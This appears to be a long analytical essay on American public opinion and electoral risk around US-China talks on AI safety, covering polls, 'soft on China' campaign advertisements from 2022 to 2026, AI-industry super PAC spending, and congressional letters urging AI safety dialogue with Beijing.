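Americans are worried about AI for reasons that have little to do with China. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it, and that most worry about models acting on their own to harm people.

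Half of Americans regard AI as a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next decade, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Affordability vs. Accountability*. In the Council's July survey, 41 per cent called China's territorial ambitions a critical threat. Politicians who talk about AI only as a race with China therefore ignore a fear at least as common as fear of China.

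In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter regulation of AI against the possible loss of the American lead to China, rather than rate safety and competition separately. A majority still preferred stricter regulation, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Trump and Senator Ted Cruz have both argued against regulation by citing that possible loss, so the question resembles a real political dispute.

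These results are only indirect evidence about AI talks. If most voters would accept strict rules at home even when China might pull ahead, they should find it easier to accept limits that also bind China. But limits on both countries require some trust in Beijing, and only 17 per cent of Americans have confidence in Xi Jinping to do the right thing in world affairs. A voter could reasonably support American regulation, which Washington can enforce, but oppose a joint slowdown because China might cheat.

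Voters have less to accept in talks about AI accidents than in a slowdown, because the talks don't require either country to give up its lead. Since 57 per cent of Americans favour engagement with China in general and larger shares are worried about AI, a majority would probably support such talks. Support for a treaty to slow AI development is harder to guess.

A pollster could find out by giving each quarter of a sample a different question:

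- Should the United States and China hold talks to prevent AI accidents?
- Should they hold such talks even if China might use them to catch up?
- Should the United States slow its AI development if China promises to do the same?
- Should it do so if inspectors can check that China is complying?

If support rose sharply between the third and fourth versions, much of the opposition to a slowdown would come from distrust of Beijing. If support hardly changed, opponents would more likely want the United States to win the race whatever China does.

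### How an unpopular attack can still cost votes

Polls about priorities give a rough measure of salience, the weight an issue has in people's votes. *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 Chicago Council poll that asked Americans what mattered most to their vote in the midterms. The cost of living came first with 37 per cent, followed by government corruption and control of Congress with 19 per cent each. Only 2 per cent named the war with Iran, although the United States had been fighting it that year. AI talks with China are unlikely to decide more votes than a war.

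Responsible Statecraft cites a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov in which 3 per cent of Americans said they worried about competition with China in their daily lives. But foreign policy can affect voters through prices. Smeltz and colleagues found that 86 per cent thought the Iran war was bad for the cost of living, so the war may have influenced many more votes than the 2 per cent suggests. Tariffs on China can also raise prices, but a meeting about AI accidents doesn't.

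A position can still be politically risky when voters on average care little about the issue, because a small group may care a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 per cent of 10,000 voters support AI talks with China, but the issue decides the vote of only 1 per cent of those supporters, or 70 people. Another 20 per cent oppose talks, and the issue decides the vote of 5 per cent of them, or 100 people.

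Supporters: 10,000 × 0.70 × 0.01 = 70 votes

Opponents: 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 100 votes

A candidate who proposes talks gains 70 votes and loses 100, even though supporters of talks outnumber opponents by more than three to one. The gains and losses would be equal if the issue decided the votes of 3.5 per cent of opponents.

This version assumes that all 170 votes are available to either candidate, which is unrealistic. A Democrat loses nothing if a voter who hates the idea of talks was going to choose the Republican anyway. Pew's figures give a rough idea of how many such voters there are. Republicans and people who lean Republican are 46 per cent of adults, and 44 per cent of them call China an enemy. That is about 20 per cent of all adults, or roughly seven in ten of the 28 per cent who call China an enemy.

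Suppose 70 of the 100 strongly opposed voters normally vote Republican and 30 vote Democratic, while 40 of the 70 strongly supportive voters normally vote Democratic and 30 vote Republican. A candidate can lose only their own party's usual voters and gain only the other party's.

| Candidate who proposes talks | Votes gained | Votes lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes available | 70 | 100 | −30 |
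| Democrat | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Republican | 40 | 70 | −30 |

Given the same opinions among voters, the proposal causes a net loss of votes for the Republican but not for the Democrat. This weakens the hawk's advantage, the theory that voters more readily forgive politicians with hawkish records. A Republican hawk may be more persuasive, but more of the people who need persuading are Republicans. If the candidate's record cut the defection rate among opponents from 5 to 2 per cent, the Republican would lose 28 votes instead of 70, for a net gain of 12.

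The danger is greater in a Republican primary, because the voters who oppose talks don't already support the other party. Suppose that 45 per cent of 10,000 primary voters favour talks and 55 per cent oppose them, roughly the current Republican split on engagement in general. At the original rates, the candidate gains 1 per cent of the supporters (45 votes) and loses 5 per cent of the opponents (275 votes), a net loss of 2.3 per cent of the electorate. Republicans may therefore have good reason to fear an attack from their own party even if the general public favours talks.

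These results are not estimates, because the rates of 1 and 5 per cent could easily be wrong. Some polls of Trump voters find strong feelings on particular China issues. The Asia Group cites one in which 68 per cent "strongly" supported blocking Chinese purchases of American land, and 54 per cent strongly supported ending investment of public employees' retirement funds in Chinese firms. But voters who feel strongly about land near home may not care about a diplomatic meeting, and pollsters can't infer even from strong support whether someone would abandon a candidate.

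Voters' priorities can also change during a campaign. The Chicago Council measured them in July, before most voters were paying attention, and an attack is meant to make people care about something they had ignored. A candidate therefore needs to know how voters react after hearing the accusation.

### Measuring the attack cost

The figures above cover opinions and priorities, but none of them measures how many votes a candidate would lose if attacked for supporting AI talks with China. The survey experiments by Mattes and Weeks come closer, but they measured approval of a president, and people can disapprove of a decision and still vote for the person who made it.

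A candidate-choice experiment would test whether voters punish support for AI safety talks with China. Respondents see two fictional candidates side by side and say which they would vote for. In every pair, one candidate supports the talks and the other opposes them. The researcher randomly varies each candidate's party, experience and positions on issues such as taxes, abortion and the cost of living, so the effects of these differences should cancel out over many pairs. If candidates who support talks win 49 per cent of the choices, their support lowers their vote share by about one point from an even split.

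A researcher needs about 19,600 choices to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 49 from 50 per cent at the usual standard of statistical significance. If each respondent makes ten choices, that requires about 2,000 respondents, close to the size of the Chicago Council's July 2025 sample. The real number would be somewhat higher because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

To measure how much support a candidate loses because of an attack, as well as because of the position itself, the researcher would randomly divide respondents into three groups. The first sees only the candidates' positions. The second also reads an opponent's charge that the candidate is helping the Chinese Communist Party, and the third also reads the charge and a reply, such as that the candidate supports strict chip controls too. The difference in support between the first two groups is the additional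 loss from the attack, and the difference between the second and third is how much of that loss a reply can recover.

The result would still be too high for a real election, because everyone in the experiment reads about the talks. If the attack lowers support by two points among voters who see it, and only a fifth of voters do, the overall loss is 0.4 points, which would rarely matter outside a very close race. The experiment would also need a separate sample of Republican primary voters, because an average across the whole electorate could hide their reaction, which Republican members have most reason to fear.

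## Whether "soft on China" attacks decide elections

American candidates run many advertisements about China, but there is little evidence of how many votes they change. The content of the advertisements is easier to study. It shows what opponents look for when calling someone soft on China, and so what a supporter of engagement with China on AI might one day have to answer.

### How the advertisements work

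In *2022 candidates use ads vowing to be tough on China*, Kertscher (2022) reviewed a batch of these advertisements for the fact-checking site PolitiFact at the start of the 2022 primaries. In some, candidates promised to be tough on China, and in others they accused a rival of being too close to it. Such an accusation requires some link between the rival and China, which could be a vote, an investment, a family business or even a friendly greeting. Some of the attacks came from super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates.

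| Target | Attacker | Alleged link | Facts behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave McCormick, Senate, Pennsylvania | Mehmet Oz, Republican rival | Ran a hedge fund friendly to China | The fund managed about $1.5 billion for Chinese investors | Oz won the primary by under 1,000 votes |
| Greg Abbott, governor of Texas | Don Huffines, Republican rival | Put taxpayers' money into Chinese companies | State pension funds made the investments | Abbott won |
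| Eric Schmitt, Senate, Missouri | Super PAC for Eric Greitens, Republican rival | Backed a state law that helped China | PolitiFact rated the claim half true | Schmitt won |
| Jane Timken, Senate, Ohio | Super PAC for Josh Mandel, Republican rival | Her family's firm moved jobs to China | The firm belonged to her husband's family | Both lost |
| April Becker, House, Nevada | John Kovacs, Republican rival | Said "Happy Chinese New Year" | She was at a Lunar New Year parade, and had called for a boycott of the Beijing Olympics | Becker won the primary |
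| Ron Johnson, senator for Wisconsin | Democratic Senate campaign committee | Rewarded firms that outsource to China | The 2017 tax law he supported had no provision specifically about China | Johnson won |

Only one of the six attackers won. That is a small sample chosen by a journalist, and challengers often attack whoever is ahead, so the targets may have been likely to win anyway. But these results don't support the idea that the charge usually works.

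Some of the advertisements attacked measures meant to help America compete with China. Young Kim, a Republican congresswoman from California, said a bill promoted by the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, "plays right into Xi Jinping's hands", while Democrats said it would increase American chip production. A Florida group called Stand Up To China said President Biden's Build Back Better bill would be a "huge payday" for Chinese manufacturers, a claim PolitiFact rated false. A candidate who supports both AI talks and strict chip controls therefore can't assume the controls will prevent an attack.

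James Lewis of CSIS told PolitiFact that candidates face "no risk of offending anyone or losing any votes" by criticising China. Dennis Goldford, a political scientist at Drake University, thought the attacks were partly meant to raise turnout, because fewer casual voters take part in midterms and a foreign threat gets committed voters to the polls. If he is right, an attack could help the attacker without changing anyone's mind about the target.

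### Tim Ryan's advertisement

Lewis's claim that nobody takes offence was wrong within weeks. Tim Ryan, a Democratic congressman running for the Senate in Ohio, released a one-minute advertisement in which he repeatedly told audiences of workers that China was the problem, saying "It is us versus China". The advertisement was part of a $3.3 million campaign. All Republican candidates together had spent $5.4 million on advertisements mentioning China since the start of that election cycle, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact that Fox News (2022) published in late March.

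Asian American groups objected at once, according to Roll Call's *Facing criticism, Tim Ryan defends anti-China ad in Ohio Senate race*. Grace Meng, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, asked Ryan to stop airing the advertisement. Shekar Narasimhan, chairman of the AAPI Victory Fund, a super PAC that supports Asian American and Pacific Islander candidates, said it left Americans of East Asian descent "vulnerable to attacks". The fund's president, Brad Jenkins, said he welcomed debate about Chinese trade policy but called the advertisement "lazy" and pointed out that nobody in the footage looked Asian.

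Ryan replied that he would "never apologize" for taking on China and fighting for Ohio's workers. His campaign noted that he had voted for Meng's resolution condemning violence against Asian Americans. Herb Asher, a political scientist at Ohio State University, defended the message as consistent with Ryan's long focus on manufacturing jobs, but found the repetition heavy-handed and saw very few policy proposals.

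Ryan lost to the Republican JD Vance by about six points in a state Trump had won by eight in 2020. He may have done slightly better than another Democrat would have, but he differed from other Democrats in many ways besides this advertisement.

### The 2024 races

Two years later, many more Democrats were using China in their campaigns. Late in the campaign, Goodwin (2024) reported in the Washington Post article *As China’s power grows, US election candidates are using it as attack* that AdImpact had so far recorded 171 advertisements mentioning China for congressional or presidential candidates. Republicans and their allies had bought 82 per cent of the China-related advertisements in Senate races in the 2020 cycle, but only 36 per cent over the same period of the 2024 cycle.

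That drop could come entirely from Democrats running more advertisements, so it doesn't mean Republicans had lost interest in China. Democrats were defending Senate seats in several industrial states, and Goodwin explains that they used China to make their Republican opponents unacceptable to Republican-leaning voters, who are the most suspicious of Beijing.

In Pennsylvania, the Democratic senator Bob Casey attacked McCormick, who was running again, over his hedge fund's investments. In one advertisement, Casey accused him of investing in "China's biggest maker of fentanyl", the drug behind much of the state's overdose crisis. McCormick answered that the company, Humanwell, made legal fentanyl for medical use. Casey also used a recording of Trump criticising McCormick during the 2022 primary, when Trump was backing Oz. McCormick's campaign called Casey "weak on China" for voting for the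 Inflation Reduction Act, saying the law's tax credits for electric cars would enrich Chinese industry.

In Michigan, both sides made charges with little evidence. Elissa Slotkin, the Democrat, accused Mike Rogers of "helping Chinese companies get access to the US" while the logo of the telecoms firm Huawei appeared on screen. Rogers had worked for AT&T and Nokia, but PolitiFact found no evidence that he had helped either with deals involving Huawei. Republicans called Slotkin "Shanghai Slotkin" and said she had signed a secrecy agreement about Gotion's planned battery factory. The Detroit News found that a member of her staff had signed it to get information about the project, which was outside her district.

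Sherrod Brown, then Ohio's Democratic senator, attacked Bernie Moreno, a former car dealer, for having sold Chinese-made SUVs. In one advertisement, a former car worker said those cars had led to his plant's closure. Moreno himself promised to crack down on China. In Montana, the Democratic senator Jon Tester opened his campaign with an advertisement about his efforts to stop Chinese purchases of farmland. His opponent, Tim Sheehy, replied that Chinese ownership of farmland had "soared" on Tester's watch.

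| State | Winner | Winning margin | Voters who would have had to switch | Trump's margin in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | McCormick (Republican) | 0.2 points, about 15,000 votes | About 7,600 | 1.7 points |
| Michigan | Slotkin (Democrat) | 0.3 points, about 19,000 votes | About 9,500 | 1.4 points |
| Ohio | Moreno (Republican) | 3.6 points, about 206,000 votes | About 103,000 | 11.2 points |
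| Montana | Sheehy (Republican) | 7.1 points, about 43,000 votes | About 21,700 | 19.9 points |

The number of switchers is half the margin, because each switcher takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

Republicans also attacked Tim Walz, Kamala Harris's running mate, for his trips to China. Walz had taught English in China as a young man, organised annual student trips there and returned dozens of times. He had also served on a congressional commission on human rights in China. Vance, by then Trump's running mate, joked that Harris had outsourced the choice of Walz to China. James Comer, a Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, asked the FBI for information on Walz's Chinese contacts and said it was "possible" that China had groomed him. Neither had evidence that Walz worked for Beijing. Walz's spokesman replied that Walz had stood up to the Chinese Communist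 Party throughout his career.

The Walz case is more relevant to AI engagement than the Senate races because his repeated visits to China were enough for an accusation. His critics did not need to show that he had profited from China or voted for something Beijing wanted. American scientists and former officials who attend Track II meetings could face the same charge if they later ran for office. Harris and Walz lost, but voters had much bigger reasons to choose between Harris and Trump than Walz's trips.

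### Why wins and losses reveal so little

Both sides attacked each other over China in all four Senate races, and there is no comparable race without such attacks against which to measure their effect.

The four Democrats also did better than Harris in their states. Casey's and Slotkin's margins were about a point and a half better than hers, Brown's more than seven points better and Tester's nearly thirteen. Brown and Tester had each won three Senate elections before 2024 and had loyal supporters who liked them for reasons other than China, so their tough line on China may not explain why they did so much better than Harris.

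A losing candidate's advertisements may still have won votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Casey would have lost by 0.8 points without any advertisements about China, that his own improved his margin by 1 point, and that McCormick's reduced it by 0.4. Casey would then have lost by 0.2 points even though his advertisements were more effective than McCormick's. If the two effects had been equal, they would have cancelled out, and a study of the final result would have found no effect even though both campaigns had changed votes.

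Very small effects can also decide a close race. In Pennsylvania, about 7,600 voters, or one in 900, could have changed the result by switching sides. The China advertisements could easily have moved that many, but so could a presidential candidate's visit or brief rain in Philadelphia. In Montana, the advertisements would have had to move about one voter in 28, which is much less plausible for a single issue.

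Campaigns spend most where the race is close, and they attack opponents over China where they think voters will respond, such as in places that have lost factories to Chinese competition. Those places may already be turning against one party. If a researcher found that the party's candidates did badly where they faced many China attacks, the cause might be the closed factories rather than the attacks.

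Political groups nevertheless like to claim credit for election results. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, boasted after Brown's defeat in 2024 that it had ended his time in the Senate. It later claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A party could make "soft on China" attacks look powerful in the same way, by counting every safe seat in which it had used them.

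There is no widely cited academic estimate of how many votes an advertisement about China changes, or of the effect of similar advertisements about other foreign policy issues. Zachary Peskowitz of Emory University told PolitiFact in 2022 that advertisements about China were likely to work on primary voters who worried about the country's rise or had worked in industries exposed to its exports. During the 2020 campaign, Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, questioned whether voters would respond to Republican efforts to blame China for the pandemic and tie Biden to it, according to Bloomberg Government.

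Researchers could estimate the effect of these attacks by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets. Campaigns buy airtime by market, so similar people on either side of a border can see very different advertisements. Suppose voters on one side saw an average of 20 more China attacks than those on the other, and the target did 0.4 points worse there after allowing for past elections. That would suggest a loss of 0.02 points per viewing. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the China attacks from that of the campaign's other advertisements, which is difficult when the campaign buys more of all of them at once. Advertisements on streaming services and social media also don't follow these borders.

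A campaign could measure the attack's effect more reliably by choosing at random which areas receive it. Campaigns and their consultants do test messages, but they have little reason to publish the results. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) argues that the choice of message is itself evidence, because campaigns poll and test before they spend heavily. That is a fair point, and it applies to messages about China too. But a test soon after someone watches a video doesn't show whether the effect will last until election day, and a consultant may think a message is worthwhile simply because the other side is using it.

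### China in the 2026 campaign

Campaign advertising in 2026 focused on topics other than China. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) lists the fifteen most common topics in each party's broadcast advertisements from January 2025 to 2 August 2026. China, trade and AI aren't on any of the lists, while immigration, policing, health care and the cost of living are near the top. In Senate races, the least common topic listed appeared in 8.8 per cent of airings on the Republican side and 11.5 per cent on the Democratic side. In House races, the figures were 9.0 and 12.2 per cent.

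Those figures set a fairly high ceiling on how often China can have come up as a topic. Up to one in twelve Republican airings in Senate races could have been about China without China making the list. The count also excludes streaming and digital advertising, and coders may have classified an attack about Chinese purchases of farmland under farming.

Other summaries of the campaign had similar findings. An analysis of advertisements up to February 2026 found that both parties "barely" acknowledged foreign policy, according to Axios' *Trump dominates Republican midterm ads for House, Senate* (2026). The Washington Post concluded in October that campaign advertisements were "all about the economy", as quoted in Political Wire's *Key Takeaways from Midterm Campaign Advertising* (2026). By the end of October, government ethics featured more heavily in federal general-election advertising than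 in any cycle since at least 2012, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). Neither AdImpact nor the Wesleyan project seems to have published a final count for China, chips or AI as a whole.

Republicans made one organised attempt to use China as an election issue. In late July, their House campaign committee launched digital advertisements against vulnerable Democrats who opposed Trump's tariffs on China and other countries, according to Political Wire's *New GOP Ads Slam Democrats Opposed to Trump’s Tariffs* (2026). CNBC called tariffs an "unlikely issue" for Republicans to raise. Most Americans blamed the tariffs for higher prices, and by October Democrats were attacking Republicans for supporting them, according to PBS News' *Trump wants the midterms to be all about him* (2026). A tough policy on China can evidently become an electoral weakness when voters think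 it raises prices.

Some advertisements used Chinese or Asian stereotypes without making a policy argument. In *Republicans lean into anti-Asian messaging ahead of the midterms*, Samson (2026) describes a 15-second video that used gong sounds and bamboo-style lettering to attack Kimberly Yee, Arizona's Republican state treasurer. Yee blamed her opponent, Tom Horne, who denied involvement. Asian American groups' objections to Ryan's advertisement apply more strongly to this video, because it presented an American politician as foreign.

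Data centres attracted far more attention than AI policy towards China. From January to August, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres in races for governor, the House and the Senate, according to an NPR analysis of AdImpact data in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). The parties' shares of the money were almost equal, though 127 different advertisements supported Democrats and 67 supported Republicans. The total of 194 is higher than the 171 advertisements that had mentioned China when the Washington Post counted them in 2024, although the two counts cover different offices and most of the data-centre money went into races for governor. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements on the subject.

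Most of these advertisements blamed data centres for high electricity bills. A Republican operative told NPR that America needs the centres to win the race against China, but would say so only anonymously because views within the party varied. Republican candidates who discussed data centres in their advertisements mostly promised to restrain them. Byron Donalds, the party's nominee for governor of Florida, ran on protecting families from centres that "jack up utility rates". Many candidates from the more hawkish party thus campaigned on household bills rather than competition with China when the two conflicted.

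Democrats extended the attack to the technology industry as a whole. Tech Oversight, which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and state races in which Democrats or their allies ran paid ads with such messages, at a cost of about $60 million by some estimates. It had found only two such ads between 2020 and 2024. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats spent another $4 million late in the campaign to test worries about AI in four competitive House districts. None of these totals measures China attacks, and the $45 million and $60 million can't be added because they partly overlap.

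### Money from the AI industry

Two networks of political groups with money from AI companies or their investors took part in the midterms, and they disagree about regulation. Leading the Future opposes rules that it thinks would hold back innovation. It has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Public First Action wants safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic.

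Neither network talks much about AI to voters. Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative site Bellingcat, found that the same organisation praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and a Republican in Texas for belonging to it. The messages therefore reflect local voters more than the donors' views.

Before the March primary in that Texas race, American Mission, a branch of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on a television advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House, according to The Texas Tribune. The advertisement said he supported investment in Texas technology to "defeat China" and didn't mention AI. Gober won the nomination. American Mission also supported Jace Yarbrough, who argued that America would give China the advantage "if we tie our own hands on energy".

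Candidates on the other side of the regulation debate were hardly softer on China. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat backed by a group aligned with Public First Action, wanted to use export controls on chips to win the AI race with China. Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican with similar backing, also wanted stronger controls. These candidates could support AI regulation at home without proposing to work with Beijing, and their tough positions on chips gave opponents less to attack.

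Alex Bores was the most obvious target for a China attack. As a New York state legislator he had written an AI regulation bill, and opponents of such laws often argue that they would help China overtake America. The two networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores in a Democratic House primary, which he lost in June. These figures come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis for The Intercept, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). No advertisement accusing Bores of helping China seems to have surfaced, though the race's many advertisements would be worth checking.

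His defeat may worry officials more than any China attack, because regulating AI brought a well-funded industry into the race against him. Ian Vandewalker, an expert on political money at New York University's Brennan Center, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers might be afraid of angering AI companies. If an official wanted binding limits on AI in both the United States and China, the industry could pay for ads accusing that official of helping China.

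### The November results

Brown's return to the Senate is the best-documented result that bears on these attacks. He ran against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, in a special election for the seat Vance had given up. This time his supporters spent millions calling Husted "the face of data centers" and blaming him for tax breaks and high electricity bills, according to MPR News. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours AI regulation, also ran a $2.5 million advertising campaign against Husted and another Republican senator, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026).

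Brown won despite being heavily outspent. Between 8 and 27 September, his side accounted for 36 per cent of the $90 million spent on advertising in the race, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026). White puts the cryptocurrency industry's total spending against him at $64 million.

Political conditions probably explain more of the difference between Brown's 2024 and 2026 results than his change of message from Chinese SUVs to data centres does. In 2024 he was on the ballot with Trump, who won Ohio by 11 points, while in 2026 he ran in a midterm when Trump was unpopular and Democrats gained seats around the country.

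Republicans also lost their House majority despite their tariff campaign. This is only weak evidence that China attacks are ineffective, because the party was defending an unpopular president during a war that had raised prices. A better test would compare the Democrats the committee targeted with similar Democrats it did not target, adjusting for its preference for close races.

Pete Ricketts, one of the Republicans who had tried to stop chip sales to China, kept his Senate seat in Nebraska. The attacks Tech Oversight recorded against him were about tax breaks for Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million opposing his independent challenger, Dan Osborn. Ricketts's hawkish record on China did not obviously hurt him, but nothing suggests that it won him the race.

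Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by the AI super PACs lost, including their biggest general-election bet. Public First, the rival network, called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an interest in saying so. The losses are weak evidence of whether voters want to compete or cooperate with China, since the groups' advertisements often avoided even the subject of AI.

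### Whether anyone has been attacked over AI talks

No advertisement in 2022, 2024 or 2026 seems to have attacked a candidate for supporting AI talks with China. The documented attacks concern investments, jobs, land, tariffs, votes on industrial policy and personal contacts. The criticism of Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026 came from officials and the media, and he wasn't running for office that year.

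The 2024 campaign is better evidence because the Biden administration held official AI talks with China that May, and Republicans had several months to use them against Biden and then Harris. The attacks Goodwin describes were instead about Walz's student trips and a secrecy agreement signed by Slotkin's staffer. Her article isn't a complete list, and someone may have mentioned the talks in a speech or a minor digital ad. But if campaigns had thought the talks were damaging, the talks would probably have been more prominent.

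One explanation is that talks make poor material for this kind of advertisement. An attacker can easily show a factory or a fortune on television and name the workers who lost out, but an intergovernmental meeting about AI accidents has no obvious victim. In 2026, Republicans also had the problem that Trump himself had agreed to talks.

Few candidates had campaigned on AI talks, however, so the lack of attacks doesn't show that a prominent supporter of talks would be safe. An opponent who could make an advertisement out of a New Year greeting could also make one out of a photograph with Chinese scientists. Fear of attack may also have kept other candidates from proposing talks.

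A search of AdImpact's database and Google's public archive of political advertisements could at least establish whether such attacks exist. The researcher would look for advertisements that mention both China and AI, then separate those about talks from those about chips, data centres or investment. The researcher would also need to list the candidates who had publicly supported talks, because ten attacks among twelve such candidates would be a much higher rate than ten among two hundred.

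## What members of Congress have proposed, attacked and left unsaid

On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet in Washington, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on AI safety. The midterm elections were six weeks away, which would have given any member of Congress afraid to propose cooperation with China a reason to wait.

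The senators wanted common rules for developing, testing and using the most advanced AI models. In the excerpts that the Senate Commerce Committee published, they asked for discussions on monitoring models, keeping autonomous systems under human control and using technology to check that both countries comply. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) also reports that the senators compared the task to nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union and said that talks should not delay stronger safeguards at home.

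They also called existing safeguards in both countries insufficient. They noted that the American scheme for testing models before release is voluntary, while China reportedly requires testing and registration for some applications, though they weren't sure how consistently it applies those rules. An opponent could have presented that comparison as praise for Beijing.

### The request to consider a pause

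IANS reports that the senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, as part of an effort to prevent its use for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Enikos (2026), a Greek news site summarising an exclusive Politico story, also says that they raised a mutual slowdown or temporary pause. The committee's excerpts don't include the request, but the two press accounts agree, so the letter almost certainly asked Trump to consider a pause, which is much weaker than calling for one.

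The part about a pause was the riskiest in the letter because of Trump's position. He had agreed in May to begin AI safety talks, which made it politically safer for senators to support them, and the published excerpts open by welcoming his plans for a dialogue. He had done nothing similar for a pause. Enikos notes that Trump had just told the United Nations that America was ahead in AI and that he would not stifle its development.

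The committee's Democratic staff issued the press release, which featured Maria Cantwell of Washington state, one of the signers. It publicised the requests that were close to Trump's policy and left out the request for a pause, which contradicted him. An office worried about a "soft on China" attack might well do that. But press releases always leave things out, and Cantwell has worked on testing and standards for years. Politico reported the pause request on the day the senators sent the letter, so the group can't have been trying hard to hide it.

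### Who signed

IANS named Van Hollen and four of his 16 colleagues. The margins below are Kamala Harris's in the 2024 presidential election.

| Senator | State and margin | Next election when the letter went out | Record on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Van Hollen | Maryland, 29 points | 2028 | Demanded in 2025 that Trump restore export controls |
| Ben Ray Luján | New Mexico, 6 points | November 2026 | Made the same demand |
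| Maria Cantwell | Washington, 18 points | 2030 | Helped write the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Elizabeth Warren | Massachusetts, 25 points | 2030 | Made the same demand as Van Hollen |
| Tammy Duckworth | Illinois, 11 points | 2028 | Criticised chip sales after the May summit |

Of the five, Luján represents the least Democratic state, and he signed the letter six weeks before his own election. New Mexico hasn't elected a Republican senator since 2002, so the risk was modest, but he could have avoided it by waiting until after the election. No advertisement seems to have used the letter against him.

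Ten of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus represented states that Trump won in 2024, and none of the five is among those ten. That proves very little, because five names drawn at random from the caucus would include none of the ten 28 per cent of the time, and a news agency picks well-known names rather than random ones.

The full list of 17 signers could be more informative. If signing had nothing to do with a senator's state, we would expect three or four signers to be among the ten Trump-state senators. A random list would include none of the ten only about one time in 170, and one or none about one time in 19. A complete list with one or none would therefore be evidence that these senators avoided signing. It wouldn't show that they were afraid to sign, because Democrats from closely divided states also often hold more hawkish opinions.

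Retirement is harder to test. Four Democratic senators were leaving at the end of the year: Dick Durbin, Gary Peters, Jeanne Shaheen and Tina Smith. If fear silences officials, these four should have been more willing than others to sign. Among 17 names chosen at random, all four would appear about 1 per cent of the time and at least three about 13 per cent of the time, so only finding all four would be striking. IANS mentions none of them.

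A letter about chips is a useful comparison because its full list of signers is public. In October 2025, before Trump met Xi in South Korea, 12 Senate Democrats urged him not to "negotiate away" national security. Catherine Cortez Masto and Jacky Rosen of Nevada and Elissa Slotkin and Gary Peters of Michigan signed it, all from states Trump had won. Senators from such states made up a somewhat larger share of the signers than of the caucus, but a random draw of 12 caucus members would include at least four of them about one time in five. Senators from competitive states were willing to sign a letter that was tough on China, but it is unclear how many of them signed Van Hollen's.

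### Requests from the House

Five days before the senators' letter, 29 House Democrats asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for a sustained dialogue with China on AI risks, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. Grace Meng, who had asked Tim Ryan to withdraw his "us versus China" advertisement in 2022, also signed. Another signer, Yassamin Ansari, was also collecting names for a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules, according to Gold's *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (2026).

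Every House seat was up in November, so the House list of signers is a better test than the Senate's of whether electoral risk affected who signed. Most signers came from safe districts, as do most House Democrats. Thirteen Democrats had won districts in 2024 that Trump also carried, and one of them, Kristen McDonald Rivet of Michigan, signed. That is about what would be expected if the district made no difference, since about 13 per cent of all House Democrats signed, a rate that would produce one or two signers among the 13.

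IANS reports that on the day of the senators' letter, McDonald Rivet separately urged the two presidents to seek common rules to protect workers, consumers and security. She could have just signed alongside 28 others, so her separate appeal suggests she did not think the subject was politically risky in her district.

On the day of the summit, the House's bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) released a letter to Trump in which its co-chairs and AI working group called for stronger coordination with China on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting. Both co-chairs had reason to worry about the general election, because Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, represents a district Trump won in 2024, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, represents one Harris won.

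These three members count against the prediction that people in close races will keep quiet while colleagues in safe seats speak. But the caucus used tough language in its request, as the same view predicts. It wanted "clear consequences" for AI-enabled cyber activity against American infrastructure and stressed that America could keep its technological lead. Fear of attack may have affected the wording more than the decision to write.

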